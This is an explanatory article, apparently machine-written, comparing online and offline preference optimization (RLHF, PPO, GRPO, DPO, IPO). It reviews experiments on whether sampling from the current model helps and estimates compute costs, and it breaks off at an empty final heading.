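# Online versus offline preference optimization: when sampling from the current model helps

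## What is the difference between online and offline preference optimization?

Preference optimization is a late stage of language model training, after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate good answers. A person or a program compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training makes responses like it more likely. Offline preference optimization uses a fixed set of compared responses throughout training. In online preference optimization, the model writes new responses as it trains, and a person or a program has to judge each of them.

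*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) includes a typical comparison. The prompt is a Reddit post by a man who is about to propose to his girlfriend and is too nervous to relax. Two language models each summarized the post. One summary gives the proposal, the anxiety and the request for advice. The other covers the same points but ends with a wish to sleep that night and the night before. GPT-4, which the researchers used as a judge, preferred the first. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, and a training set contains many thousands of these pairs.

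The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$. It assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to the whole response $y$ given the prompt $x$. Training starts from a model already fine-tuned on good answers, and a frozen copy of that model serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from pairs, most methods assume that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the difference between two scores sets how often people prefer one response to the other. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

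$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With equal rewards, each response wins half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that people's preferences are sometimes circular (A over B, B over C, C over A). The assumption is a simplification because no single score per response can represent such preferences.

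A reward model $r_\phi$ is a network that estimates these scores. Developers usually take a copy of the starting model, add a layer that outputs one number, and adjust the parameters $\phi$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss is small when the model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one. Once the reward model exists, the policy can train against it. The standard goal is

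$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses, and the second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses, and it is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to where it started. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and because the policy may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

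Training a reward model on human comparisons and then maximizing this objective is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

### Sampling, scoring and updating

The objective averages over responses sampled from the policy. Because words are discrete, one cannot differentiate the reward directly through the sampled text. Policy-gradient methods instead sample responses, score them, and raise or lower the probability of each according to its score. The score is normally the reward minus the drift penalty, $r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$.

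REINFORCE is the simplest of these methods. It samples a batch of responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and compares each score with the batch average. The update then raises the probability of responses that scored above the average and lowers the probability of those below it. After one update, REINFORCE discards the batch and samples a new one from the updated policy. Every response is therefore on-policy, meaning that it comes from the same version of the policy that it is used to update.

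PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes several updates from each batch of responses. The policy changes with each update, so PPO tracks the ratio between a response's current probability and its probability when the policy generated it. Once that ratio is too far from 1, PPO stops using the response to push the ratio further away.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several responses to the same prompt and weights each one by how far its reward is from the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes four solutions to a mathematics problem and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every weight is zero and the reward contributes nothing to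 the update.

### DPO and IPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known fact, that the KL-regularized objective has an exact solution for any reward $r$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, which makes it far too expensive to compute, and for that reason the formula is of little direct use. Solving it for the reward helps:

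$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains contains nothing but log-probabilities under two language models. Write $\rho_\theta(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response, which measures how far training has moved its probability away from the reference policy's:

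$$\rho_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Put the policy in training where $\pi^*$ stands, and the reward-model loss turns into a loss on the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,\rho_\theta(y_l)\Big)\Big]$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and consider a single pair. Training has made the chosen response about 2.7 times as probable as it was under the reference policy, a log-ratio of +1, and has cut the probability of the rejected response by the same factor, a log-ratio of −1. The margin inside the sigmoid is $0.1\times 1 - 0.1\times(-1) = 0.2$. Then $\sigma(0.2)\approx 0.550$, and the loss is $-\log 0.550 \approx 0.598$. Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.693$, so these changes reduce the loss by only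 about 0.095. For the loss to fall to 0.1, the two log-ratios would have to differ by about 22.5.

The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It is scaled by a weight that is largest when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. In the example, the weight has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.45. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler loss without this weight, the summarization model printed the word "when" over and over. Even with the weight, the loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −3 and −5 give the same loss of 0.598 as +1 and −1, even though −3 means the chosen response has become much less likely than it was.

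Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) analyze another weakness of DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If one response always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model can fit that preference only with an infinite reward gap. DPO then drives the losing response's probability to zero whatever the value of $\beta$, and the penalty for drifting does not prevent this. Small datasets can look unanimous by chance. If 80% of people favor a response, three independent raters will all favor it about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that an ordinary reward model suffers less because in practice it underfits such data and never reaches the infinite values.

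Their remedy is identity preference optimization (IPO), which asks for a definite gap and no more:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\Big(\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the target gap is 5. The pair in the example has a gap of 2, so its squared error is 9, the same as for a gap of 8. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compare DPO and IPO on a toy problem with two responses that start out equally likely, one of which is always preferred. DPO ends up giving the preferred response all the probability at any $\beta$. IPO gives it 62% at $\beta=1$ and 99% at $\beta=0.1$, so $\beta$ still limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

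### Who writes, who labels, and which loss

In preference optimization, a developer can decide three things separately: where the responses come from, who or what judges them, and which loss turns the judgments into updates. People often conflate these decisions by using "DPO" to mean offline training and "RLHF" to mean online training.

Offline training can use responses sampled from the starting model and labels supplied by a machine, as an experiment by Rafailov and colleagues shows. For a film-review task, the researchers had the starting model write four continuations for each of 25,000 opening phrases, and formed six pairs from each set of four. A sentiment classifier picked the winner of every pair, and they then trained with DPO on the result. The training was offline because they did not update the pairs once it began.

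Those pairs were on-policy only for the first update, when the policy and the reference policy were identical. After that, the policy changes but the pairs still come from the reference policy. Methods differ in their synchronization interval $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Online training has $s=1$, offline training never refreshes that model, and semi-online training lies in between.

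DPO can run at any point on the scale between offline and online. To run it online, one samples two responses from the current policy for each prompt, has a reward model or a judge pick the better one, applies the DPO loss once, and repeats with new samples. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the IPO loss both ways, changing only whether the responses came from a fixed dataset or from the policy being trained. They did not use PPO because its design assumes fresh samples, and it is unclear how to optimize its loss on a fixed dataset.

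Offline training takes less compute than online training because it skips sampling, and it can also use less memory. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert advises computing the reference policy's log-probabilities once and storing them, which cuts peak memory by about half. Online training can't compute them in advance because the responses are generated during training.

Training on new responses can add new information about which ones are good, depending on who or what labels them. A person who compares two new responses adds a judgment that no existing dataset contained. An AI judge, a language model instructed to pick the better answer, adds the standards it learned in its own training. Lambert reports that most modern DPO relies on labels from a strong AI judge.

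A verifier is a program that checks a response against something outside the preference data, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code against tests. Each verdict on a new response therefore adds ground truth about the property it checks. A learned reward model can also score new responses, but it is fixed beforehand and its scores are extrapolations from old preference pairs, so they can be wrong where the policy's responses have moved away from those pairs. For this reason, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classes PPO with a learned reward model as a form of offline reinforcement learning, even though the policy generates new text.

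Tajwar and colleagues also sort methods by whether they use on-policy sampling and whether they have a negative gradient, an update that explicitly lowers the probability of a particular response. DPO and IPO have a negative gradient because they push down the rejected response, and policy-gradient methods have one because they give below-average responses negative weights. Filtering methods lack one because they sample several responses, discard all but the best and train on those by ordinary supervised learning. Their list does not include GRPO or online DPO, but both can be classified from the update rules above.

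| Method | On-policy sampling | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, PPO | Yes | Yes |
| GRPO | Yes | Yes |
| Online DPO, online IPO | Yes | Yes |
| DPO and IPO on fixed pairs | No | Yes |
| Repeated filtering (ReST, online best-of-N) | Yes, in batches | No |
| Filtering once, before training (offline best-of-N) | No | No |
| Supervised training on the chosen responses only | No | No |

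Methods that sample in batches depart slightly from the strict definition of online optimization. Methods such as ReST run many updates on one set of samples before drawing the next, so most of those updates use responses from a slightly older policy. PPO does the same on a shorter cycle.

### Why the benefit of sampling is a puzzle

In most of reinforcement learning, it is obvious why fresh experience helps. A program that learns a game by playing it receives the true score of every new move, which a program restricted to recordings cannot get. Tang and colleagues point out that standard RLHF is different because its reward model learns from the same preference pairs that an offline method would use directly.

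A developer with 50,000 human comparisons could use DPO to fit the policy to them. With PPO, the developer would instead fit a reward model to the comparisons, have the policy write a million new responses, and score each one with the reward model. Those million scores add no human opinions beyond the ones in the 50,000 pairs. Replacing the comparisons with a fitted reward model might even lose some of the information in them.

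Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy whenever some reward function fits the preferences best and RLHF uses that function, even if people's choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Tajwar and colleagues observe that reaching this optimum in practice would require unlimited computation and data covering all the relevant responses. Early results seemed consistent with the theory. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

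A year later, Tang and colleagues found that the online version of a loss outperformed its offline version on four datasets, though both used the same human comparisons. If the comparisons and the ideal policy are the same, why would having the model write new responses help?

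## Does sampling from the current model help when nothing else changes?

To isolate the effect of sampling, an experiment has to hold the loss, prompts and preference information fixed and change only the source of the responses. In 2024, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind came close to this with small models. Most of the explanations they tested for the advantage of online training failed. Experiments on newer models in 2025 and 2026 gave mixed results, which depend partly on how good the model's own responses are initially.

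### One loss and two sources of responses

Tang and colleagues needed labels for new responses throughout training, which human raters could not provide. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the human comparisons and treated its labels as correct. A preference model takes two responses together and predicts which one people would choose, whereas a reward model scores each response alone. They relabeled every pair in the original datasets with the golden model and started both online and offline training from the relabeled pairs.

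For the offline runs, the researchers applied the IPO loss directly to those pairs. For the online runs, they first trained a smaller, 770-million-parameter preference model on the same pairs, then used it to label the policy's new responses during training. The policies also had 770 million parameters, and all started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. Better labels cannot explain an online advantage here, because the golden model itself labeled the offline data, while an imperfect approximation of it labeled the online data.

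The four datasets cover summarization, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and Chat Arena, where users compare the answers of two chatbots side by side. Each policy responded to 2,048 prompts, and the golden model compared these responses with those of a fixed opponent, a policy that the researchers had trained online against the golden model. The prompts came from the training data, so the win rates don't measure how well the policies handle new prompts.

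Tang and colleagues then plotted win rate against the KL divergence from the starting policy, following Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), to account for over-optimization. As a policy moves away from its starting point, its true quality first rises and then falls, even though it keeps improving on its training objective. The learning rate, $\beta$ and the number of updates all affect how fast the policy moves, so a comparison after 4,000 updates could measure one method before its peak and the other well past it. Plotting against KL divergence shows how much quality each method gains for the same amount of drift.

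Tang and colleagues deliberately ignored the extra compute that online training needs, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can't tell from their result which method to choose.

On all four datasets, win rates for both methods rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The online policies generally had higher win rates at the same divergence, and their best win rates were also higher. The gap between the best win rates was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for Chat Arena and harmlessness. Tang and colleagues report these results as curves, with few exact numbers. They gave offline training more chances to do well by varying its learning rate, $\beta$ and training length and pooling the results, while they ran online training with a single setting. Earlier work had tuned that setting extensively, but only on summarization.

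### Replaying the online data in a different order

An online run trains on far more varied responses than a fixed dataset contains, because the policy keeps changing. If this variety fully explained the advantage of online training, an offline run with the same responses should do just as well. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every prompt, response and label from an online run and training offline on the saved data.

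The offline run that replayed the batches in their original order repeated the online run. It started from the same policy and used the same data at every step, so it made the same updates, apart from small numerical differences between runs on the same hardware. Another offline run used the same responses and labels in shuffled order, so the responses at each step no longer came from the policy being trained at that point.

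Offline training on the shuffled data did little better than on the original pairs, and a clear gap to online training remained. This is strong evidence that the timing of the responses matters for the IPO loss, because the test holds coverage and labels fixed. It also suggests that the benefit of online training doesn't come only from the judgments it uses, since the shuffled run had access to all of them.

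Chat Arena was an exception. The shuffled run came much closer to online performance there, and Tang and colleagues accept that on this dataset the right responses may be enough, whatever their order. They also varied the amount of shuffling. Only larger amounts visibly hurt performance, so the responses didn't have to come from exactly the current policy. In practice, nobody can use the shuffled dataset to avoid online training, because they would have to run online training to create it.

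### Pairs from a stronger writer

Shuffling could have hurt the offline runs by moving some of the weak responses from early in training to the end, where they may undo progress. More generally, offline training might suffer because mediocre policies generated its data. Tang and colleagues therefore used the final online policies, which had high win rates, to generate both responses in every pair, and labeled the pairs with the golden model.

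Offline training on these pairs went badly. The policy improved slightly on its starting point, and its win rate then stayed low even though the researchers tuned the learning rate and trained for 20,000 steps. This conflicts with the theory behind IPO. If a policy $\mu$ writes the responses in the dataset, the policy that minimizes the loss is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{p(y\succ\mu\mid x)}{\beta}\Big)$$

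where $p(y\succ\mu\mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a response from $\mu$. Take $\beta=0.1$ and two responses that the reference policy finds equally likely. One beats $\mu$'s responses half the time and the other only 5% of the time. The formula makes the better response about 90 times as probable as the worse one, since $e^{(0.5-0.05)/0.1} = e^{4.5}\approx 90$. Training on a strong writer's pairs should therefore improve a weak policy a great deal.

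Tang and colleagues suspect that the prediction fails because the formula assumes that $\mu$ gives every response some probability. In practice, a strong policy produces a narrow range of responses, so its pairs compare one good response with another and seldom include the weaker responses that the starting policy tends to produce.

To find out which pairs do help, the researchers built two more datasets on the same prompts, again with golden labels. In the first, each pair had one response from the starting policy and one from an online policy after 800 steps. In the second, one response came from the 800-step policy and the other from the 4,000-step policy. Both datasets contained pairs with a clear difference in quality, but offline training did better on the first, which was the only one of the two with responses from the starting policy. Training on the second did no better than training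 on pairs in which the 4,000-step policy wrote both responses, so a clear difference in quality was not enough.

The original dataset was also competitive with the pairs from the starting policy and the 800-step policy, doing better on some tasks and worse on others. Its responses were close to what the starting policy would write, because the researchers had fine-tuned that policy on both responses of every pair. Tang and colleagues conclude that offline data helps most when it is close to the starting policy, because the first updates then resemble those of an online run.

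Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, seem to disagree. They find that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. When they held the rejected responses fixed and improved the chosen ones, DPO consistently did better, while changing the quality of the rejected responses made little difference. They also derive what DPO learns if the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

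$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

This formula resolves part of the conflict. If the same strong policy writes both responses and they are about equally good, then $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is close to 1 and the trained policy stays near the reference policy. Something similar may have happened when Tang and colleagues used the 4,000-step policy for both responses. The formula doesn't explain as easily why pairing 800-step responses with 4,000-step responses failed, because those responses did differ in quality. Distance from the starting policy seems to have been a separate problem.

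*InCo-DPO* (2025) provides further evidence against relying on strong chosen responses. In one experiment, the chosen response always came from a leading outside model and the rejected response from the model in training. The researchers dropped any pair in which the outside response had the lower reward. The trained model did worse than one trained only on pairs of its own responses. *InCo-DPO* suggests that always choosing the outside response distorted the preferences, because the model's own response was better on some prompts but was never chosen.

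### Ranking responses and writing them

DPO and IPO train a policy to rank pairs of responses, so the policy can also be used as a classifier that predicts a win for the response with the larger log-ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$. Tang and colleagues considered whether offline policies write worse responses because they are worse at this ranking than a separate preference model.

The separate preference models reached 70 to 90% accuracy on their training pairs, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%. The preference models were also generally more accurate than the policies on responses generated by an online run, but their accuracy fell as the policy drifted away from the original data. Tang and colleagues think this decline partly explains why online training eventually over-optimizes.

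However, the policies that ranked responses better didn't write better ones. By the end of training, the offline policies ranked 60 to 70% of the original pairs correctly. The online policies stayed slightly below 50%, no better than guessing, but wrote better responses. Even among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate. An online policy has no fixed set of pairs to learn, since its responses change as it improves. None of the policies ranked its own responses significantly better than chance. If preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, an optimal policy would rank its own responses almost perfectly, so all of these policies were probably far from optimal.

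This makes it unlikely that a developer could close the gap just by making an offline policy more accurate on old pairs. Tang and colleagues did not rerun their online experiments with a deliberately less accurate version of the separate preference model, so their results don't show how much that model's accuracy contributes to online training.

### A supervised loss and larger policies

IPO lowers the probability of rejected responses, and this might have caused the problem instead of the offline data. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a best-of-2 loss, which applies ordinary supervised learning to the winner of each pair, so only the log-probability $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ enters the loss. Online training still beat offline training on two of the three tasks they report. On the third, Chat Arena, there was little difference, and offline training was slightly ahead at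 high KL divergence.

With this loss, unlike in the earlier test, offline training on the shuffled data matched online training over the range of KL divergence that the runs reached. So for supervised learning on winners, it mattered which responses were in the data, but the timing of when the policy saw them hardly mattered. The strong effect of timing in the earlier test may be specific to losses that also make some responses less likely.

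Tang and colleagues also trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, using the same small preference model for labels. For each size, they divided each method's 90th-percentile win rate by that of online training. On two of three tasks, the gap between online training and offline training on shuffled data narrowed considerably as the policies grew, so larger policies may depend less on the order of the data. The gap between online training and offline training on the original pairs shrank much more slowly, and the researchers could not tell whether it would level off. The third task, Chat Arena, again showed no clear pattern, and online and offline policies performed about equally at 3 billion parameters.

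Three sizes are too few for a reliable trend, and the researchers reduced the batch size and number of training steps for the larger policies to save compute. They also acknowledge that their models were not state of the art, even for 2024.

### Online feedback with human judges

All of those experiments used a preference model to determine the winners. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the final policies in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. The researchers trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest Google PaLM 2 model they used, on Reddit summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness tasks. The offline runs used existing response pairs labeled by humans. In the online runs, a much larger model, PaLM 2-L, labeled the policy's new responses.

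They tested DPO, IPO and a third loss called SLiC, which stops pushing once the gap between the two responses is large enough:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\; 1-\beta\,(\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l))\big)$$

Three human raters compared the responses and scored their quality from 1 to 5.

| Task and loss | Online wins | Tie | Offline wins | Quality, online | Quality, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
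| Summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 | 3.23 |

On the summarization task, offline DPO overfitted quickly. Its win rate against the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's win rate kept rising and overtook it after 4,000. Guo and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint before asking the human raters, so this drop does not explain the raters' judgments. Online DPO also wrote longer responses, which raters often favor, but its summaries still had higher quality scores than offline ones of similar length.

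Sampling may not explain the full advantage, because offline training used human labels while online training used labels from PaLM 2-L. Guo and colleagues repeated the summarization experiment with smaller annotators and had Gemini Pro, another Google model, judge the results. Online DPO won 82% of comparisons against offline DPO when PaLM 2-L was the annotator, but it lost overall with the two smaller annotators, winning 47% with PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS, the smallest.

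In another run, the researchers replaced PaLM 2-L with a reward model trained on AI labels. The resulting policy won less than 30% of its comparisons with the policy trained directly on PaLM 2-L's labels. New responses were of limited use without a good judge, but a weak judge was sometimes enough to beat offline DPO. On the helpfulness task, a PaLM 2-S policy trained on labels from the smaller PaLM 2-XS won 59% of its comparisons with offline DPO.

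*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) also compared online training on AI labels with offline DPO. All the online methods except PPO reached a higher plateau than offline DPO on the paper's tasks.

### Later experiments with newer models

Many later papers changed the source of the responses and kept the loss fixed. They often call responses "on-policy" when the starting model generated all of them before training, although such training is still offline. These experiments test whether a model learns more from its own responses than from those of other models, but they provide little evidence on whether sampling again after each update helps.

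*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) found almost no overall difference between training a model with DPO on its own responses and training it on responses from a pool of different models. The study used two Llama-based models with 8 billion parameters. The prompts and the pool's responses came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Each model's own responses were sampled once from its starting checkpoint, and a large reward model stood in for human judgment. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for response length, was 27.9% with the pool's responses and 27.3% with its own. The other model's win rate was 14.2% with the pool's responses and 15.2% with its own.

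These averages combine tasks with opposite results. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its own responses gave win rates about 6 points higher in mathematics and 7 points higher in coding, but about 3 points lower in both creative writing and personal recommendations. Li and Khashabi suggest that a model's own responses help most when an answer is objectively right or wrong, and that open-ended tasks benefit from the variety of other writers. Each category is only part of one benchmark, so the pattern needs confirmation elsewhere. An equal mix of the two sources, with the same total number of pairs, beat either source alone, scoring 29.4% and 20.6% for the two models.

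Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found much larger differences in both directions. They also took prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, and labeled every pair with the same preference model, PairRM, whether its responses came from the dataset or the model. They trained each model with DPO in two rounds and tried every combination of dataset responses and the model's own, which they sampled fresh before each round. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, again corrected for length.

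| Model and starting point | Before training | Dataset responses | Own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Zephyr-7B after a round on dataset responses | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

Llama-3, the strongest model at the start, gained three times as much from its own responses as from the dataset's. Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B improved when trained on the dataset's responses and got worse when trained on their own. Zephyr gained more from the dataset's responses in the first round, but far more from its own after that.

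Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A weak policy rarely writes a good response, so few of its samples are worth rewarding, and it learns more from varied responses from elsewhere. Once the policy writes good responses often enough, its own samples become more useful. They propose using the preference model to compare the policy's responses with those in the dataset, then training on whichever source wins more often. This check predicted most of their results but failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Its responses still won more often than the dataset's, but training on the dataset next worked better.

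To try to separate the quality of the responses from the fact that the model had written them, they also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than the dataset's responses but less varied. In the first round, these pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about the same as its own responses and much less than the 12.7 points from the dataset. After a round on the dataset, another round added 8.6 points with the Llama pairs, 3.0 with the dataset and 12.5 with Zephyr's own responses. At that stage, good responses from another model gave much of the benefit, but Zephyr's own gave more.

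The Llama results in these two sets of experiments are hard to reconcile. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with almost the same win rate, trained on the same kind of prompts and were evaluated on the same benchmark. Yet Sun and colleagues found that training on a model's own responses gained about 6 points more than training on the dataset's responses, while Li and Khashabi found no advantage. The model versions, labeling models and training settings all differed, and any of these could explain the discrepancy.

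In other experiments, training on a model's own responses mostly worked better. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) found that several variants of DPO all did better when trained on the model's own responses than on other models' responses. However, the reward model that selected those responses favored length, and the trained models became more verbose. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) reports that on-policy DPO beat off-policy DPO and improved steadily with each iteration.

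*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, changed only which model wrote the training responses. When EuroLLM-9B trained on its own responses, the method came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings. Repeating the procedure with responses from aya-3B produced gains over the baseline of at most 1.7 points, and the change was often close to zero or slightly negative. *CroCo* attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality. But aya-3B is a smaller model than EuroLLM-9B, so lower quality could still account for some of the difference.

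## Does PPO beat DPO on equal data and equal compute?

DPO initially looked better than PPO. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments on Reddit summaries, DPO had a win rate of about 61%, against 57% for PPO, according to the overview *Large Language Models* (2026). A year later, two broader comparisons favored PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found PPO far ahead on difficult programming problems. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found it ahead by an average of 0.7 points across five datasets. Neither group gave the two methods equal compute, and in both sets of experiments another choice, such as how PPO was tuned or which dataset was used, changed the scores more than switching from DPO to PPO did.

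### What a comparison can hold equal

Human labels are often the scarcest resource, and *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that a human label often costs much more than an additional response from the model. A comparison that gives PPO and DPO the same number of human labels doesn't limit how many responses PPO can generate.

Comparing methods at equal gradient steps also ignores the compute used for generation, and the winner can depend on when training stops, as it did in Guo and colleagues' summarization experiment. Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence, which controls for drift but not compute. *GOPO* (2026) compares two online methods on models of different sizes, stopping training once a model's KL divergence reaches the level the smallest model reaches in 500 steps.

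Researchers can also match the number of sampled tokens, which works for comparing online methods with each other but not with offline DPO. To include offline methods, they can match floating-point operations (FLOPs) or time instead. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) stops its GRPO baseline once the run has used as much GPU time, including generation, as the paper's own method.

Matching by time still requires deciding whether to count the time spent producing the offline data. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) compares DPO with GRPO on an image generator at nearly equal time, 2.99 and 2.92 hours on eight A100 GPUs. DPO's total includes generating and scoring its training images. A developer who already had a labeled dataset could use that time for more DPO training.

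### Counting the operations

Suppose the policy has $N$ parameters and each response has $T$ tokens. A forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or $2NT$ operations per response. Training adds a backward pass that takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to $6NT$.

Offline DPO trains on both responses in a pair, for $12NT$, and runs both through the reference policy, for $4NT$. A pair therefore costs $16NT$. Online DPO must also generate $k$ responses and score each one. If the reward model is as large as the policy, generating and scoring cost $2NT$ each per response. Training on only the best and worst of the $k$ responses then gives

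$$C(k) = 16NT + 4kNT$$

Online DPO needs $24NT$ operations per pair with two samples and $48NT$ with eight, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the response length in tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model and 500-token responses, offline DPO needs about 64 trillion operations per pair, and online DPO with eight samples needs 192 trillion.

The same method gives estimates for PPO and GRPO. PPO usually trains a value model, or critic, alongside the policy. The value model predicts the reward a partly written response will earn, and PPO compares the actual reward with this prediction. GRPO has no value model, but it trains on every response in the group.

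| Operations, in units of $NT$ | Offline DPO, one pair | Online DPO, 2 samples | Online DPO, 8 samples | PPO, 1 response | GRPO, 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | 0 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| Scoring | 0 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| Reference policy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Training | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| Total | 16 | 24 | 48 | 18 | 96 |

These figures leave out the prompt, the extra compute for attention over long texts and the initial training of the reward model, which adds $12NT$ for each labeled pair. A verifier that only compares final answers uses almost no compute, so it would reduce online DPO with eight samples to $32NT$. Offline DPO uses less compute per pass, on average, if it makes several passes over the data and stores the reference policy's log-probabilities from the first.

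*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimates that supervised fine-tuning takes 11.0 hours on one H100 GPU and DPO takes 32.6, a ratio of 3.0. This roughly matches the 2.7 predicted by the operation counts, which are $16NT$ for DPO and $6NT$ for supervised fine-tuning on a single response. Some of the agreement may be coincidence, because the runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

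At equal FLOPs, offline DPO can train on three pairs for every pair that online DPO selects from eight samples. This helps most when more labeled pairs are available. Otherwise the extra compute goes to more passes over the same pairs, which can make the model worse. Xu and colleagues stopped DPO after one pass on their programming tasks because performance had deteriorated.

### Why generation takes so much time

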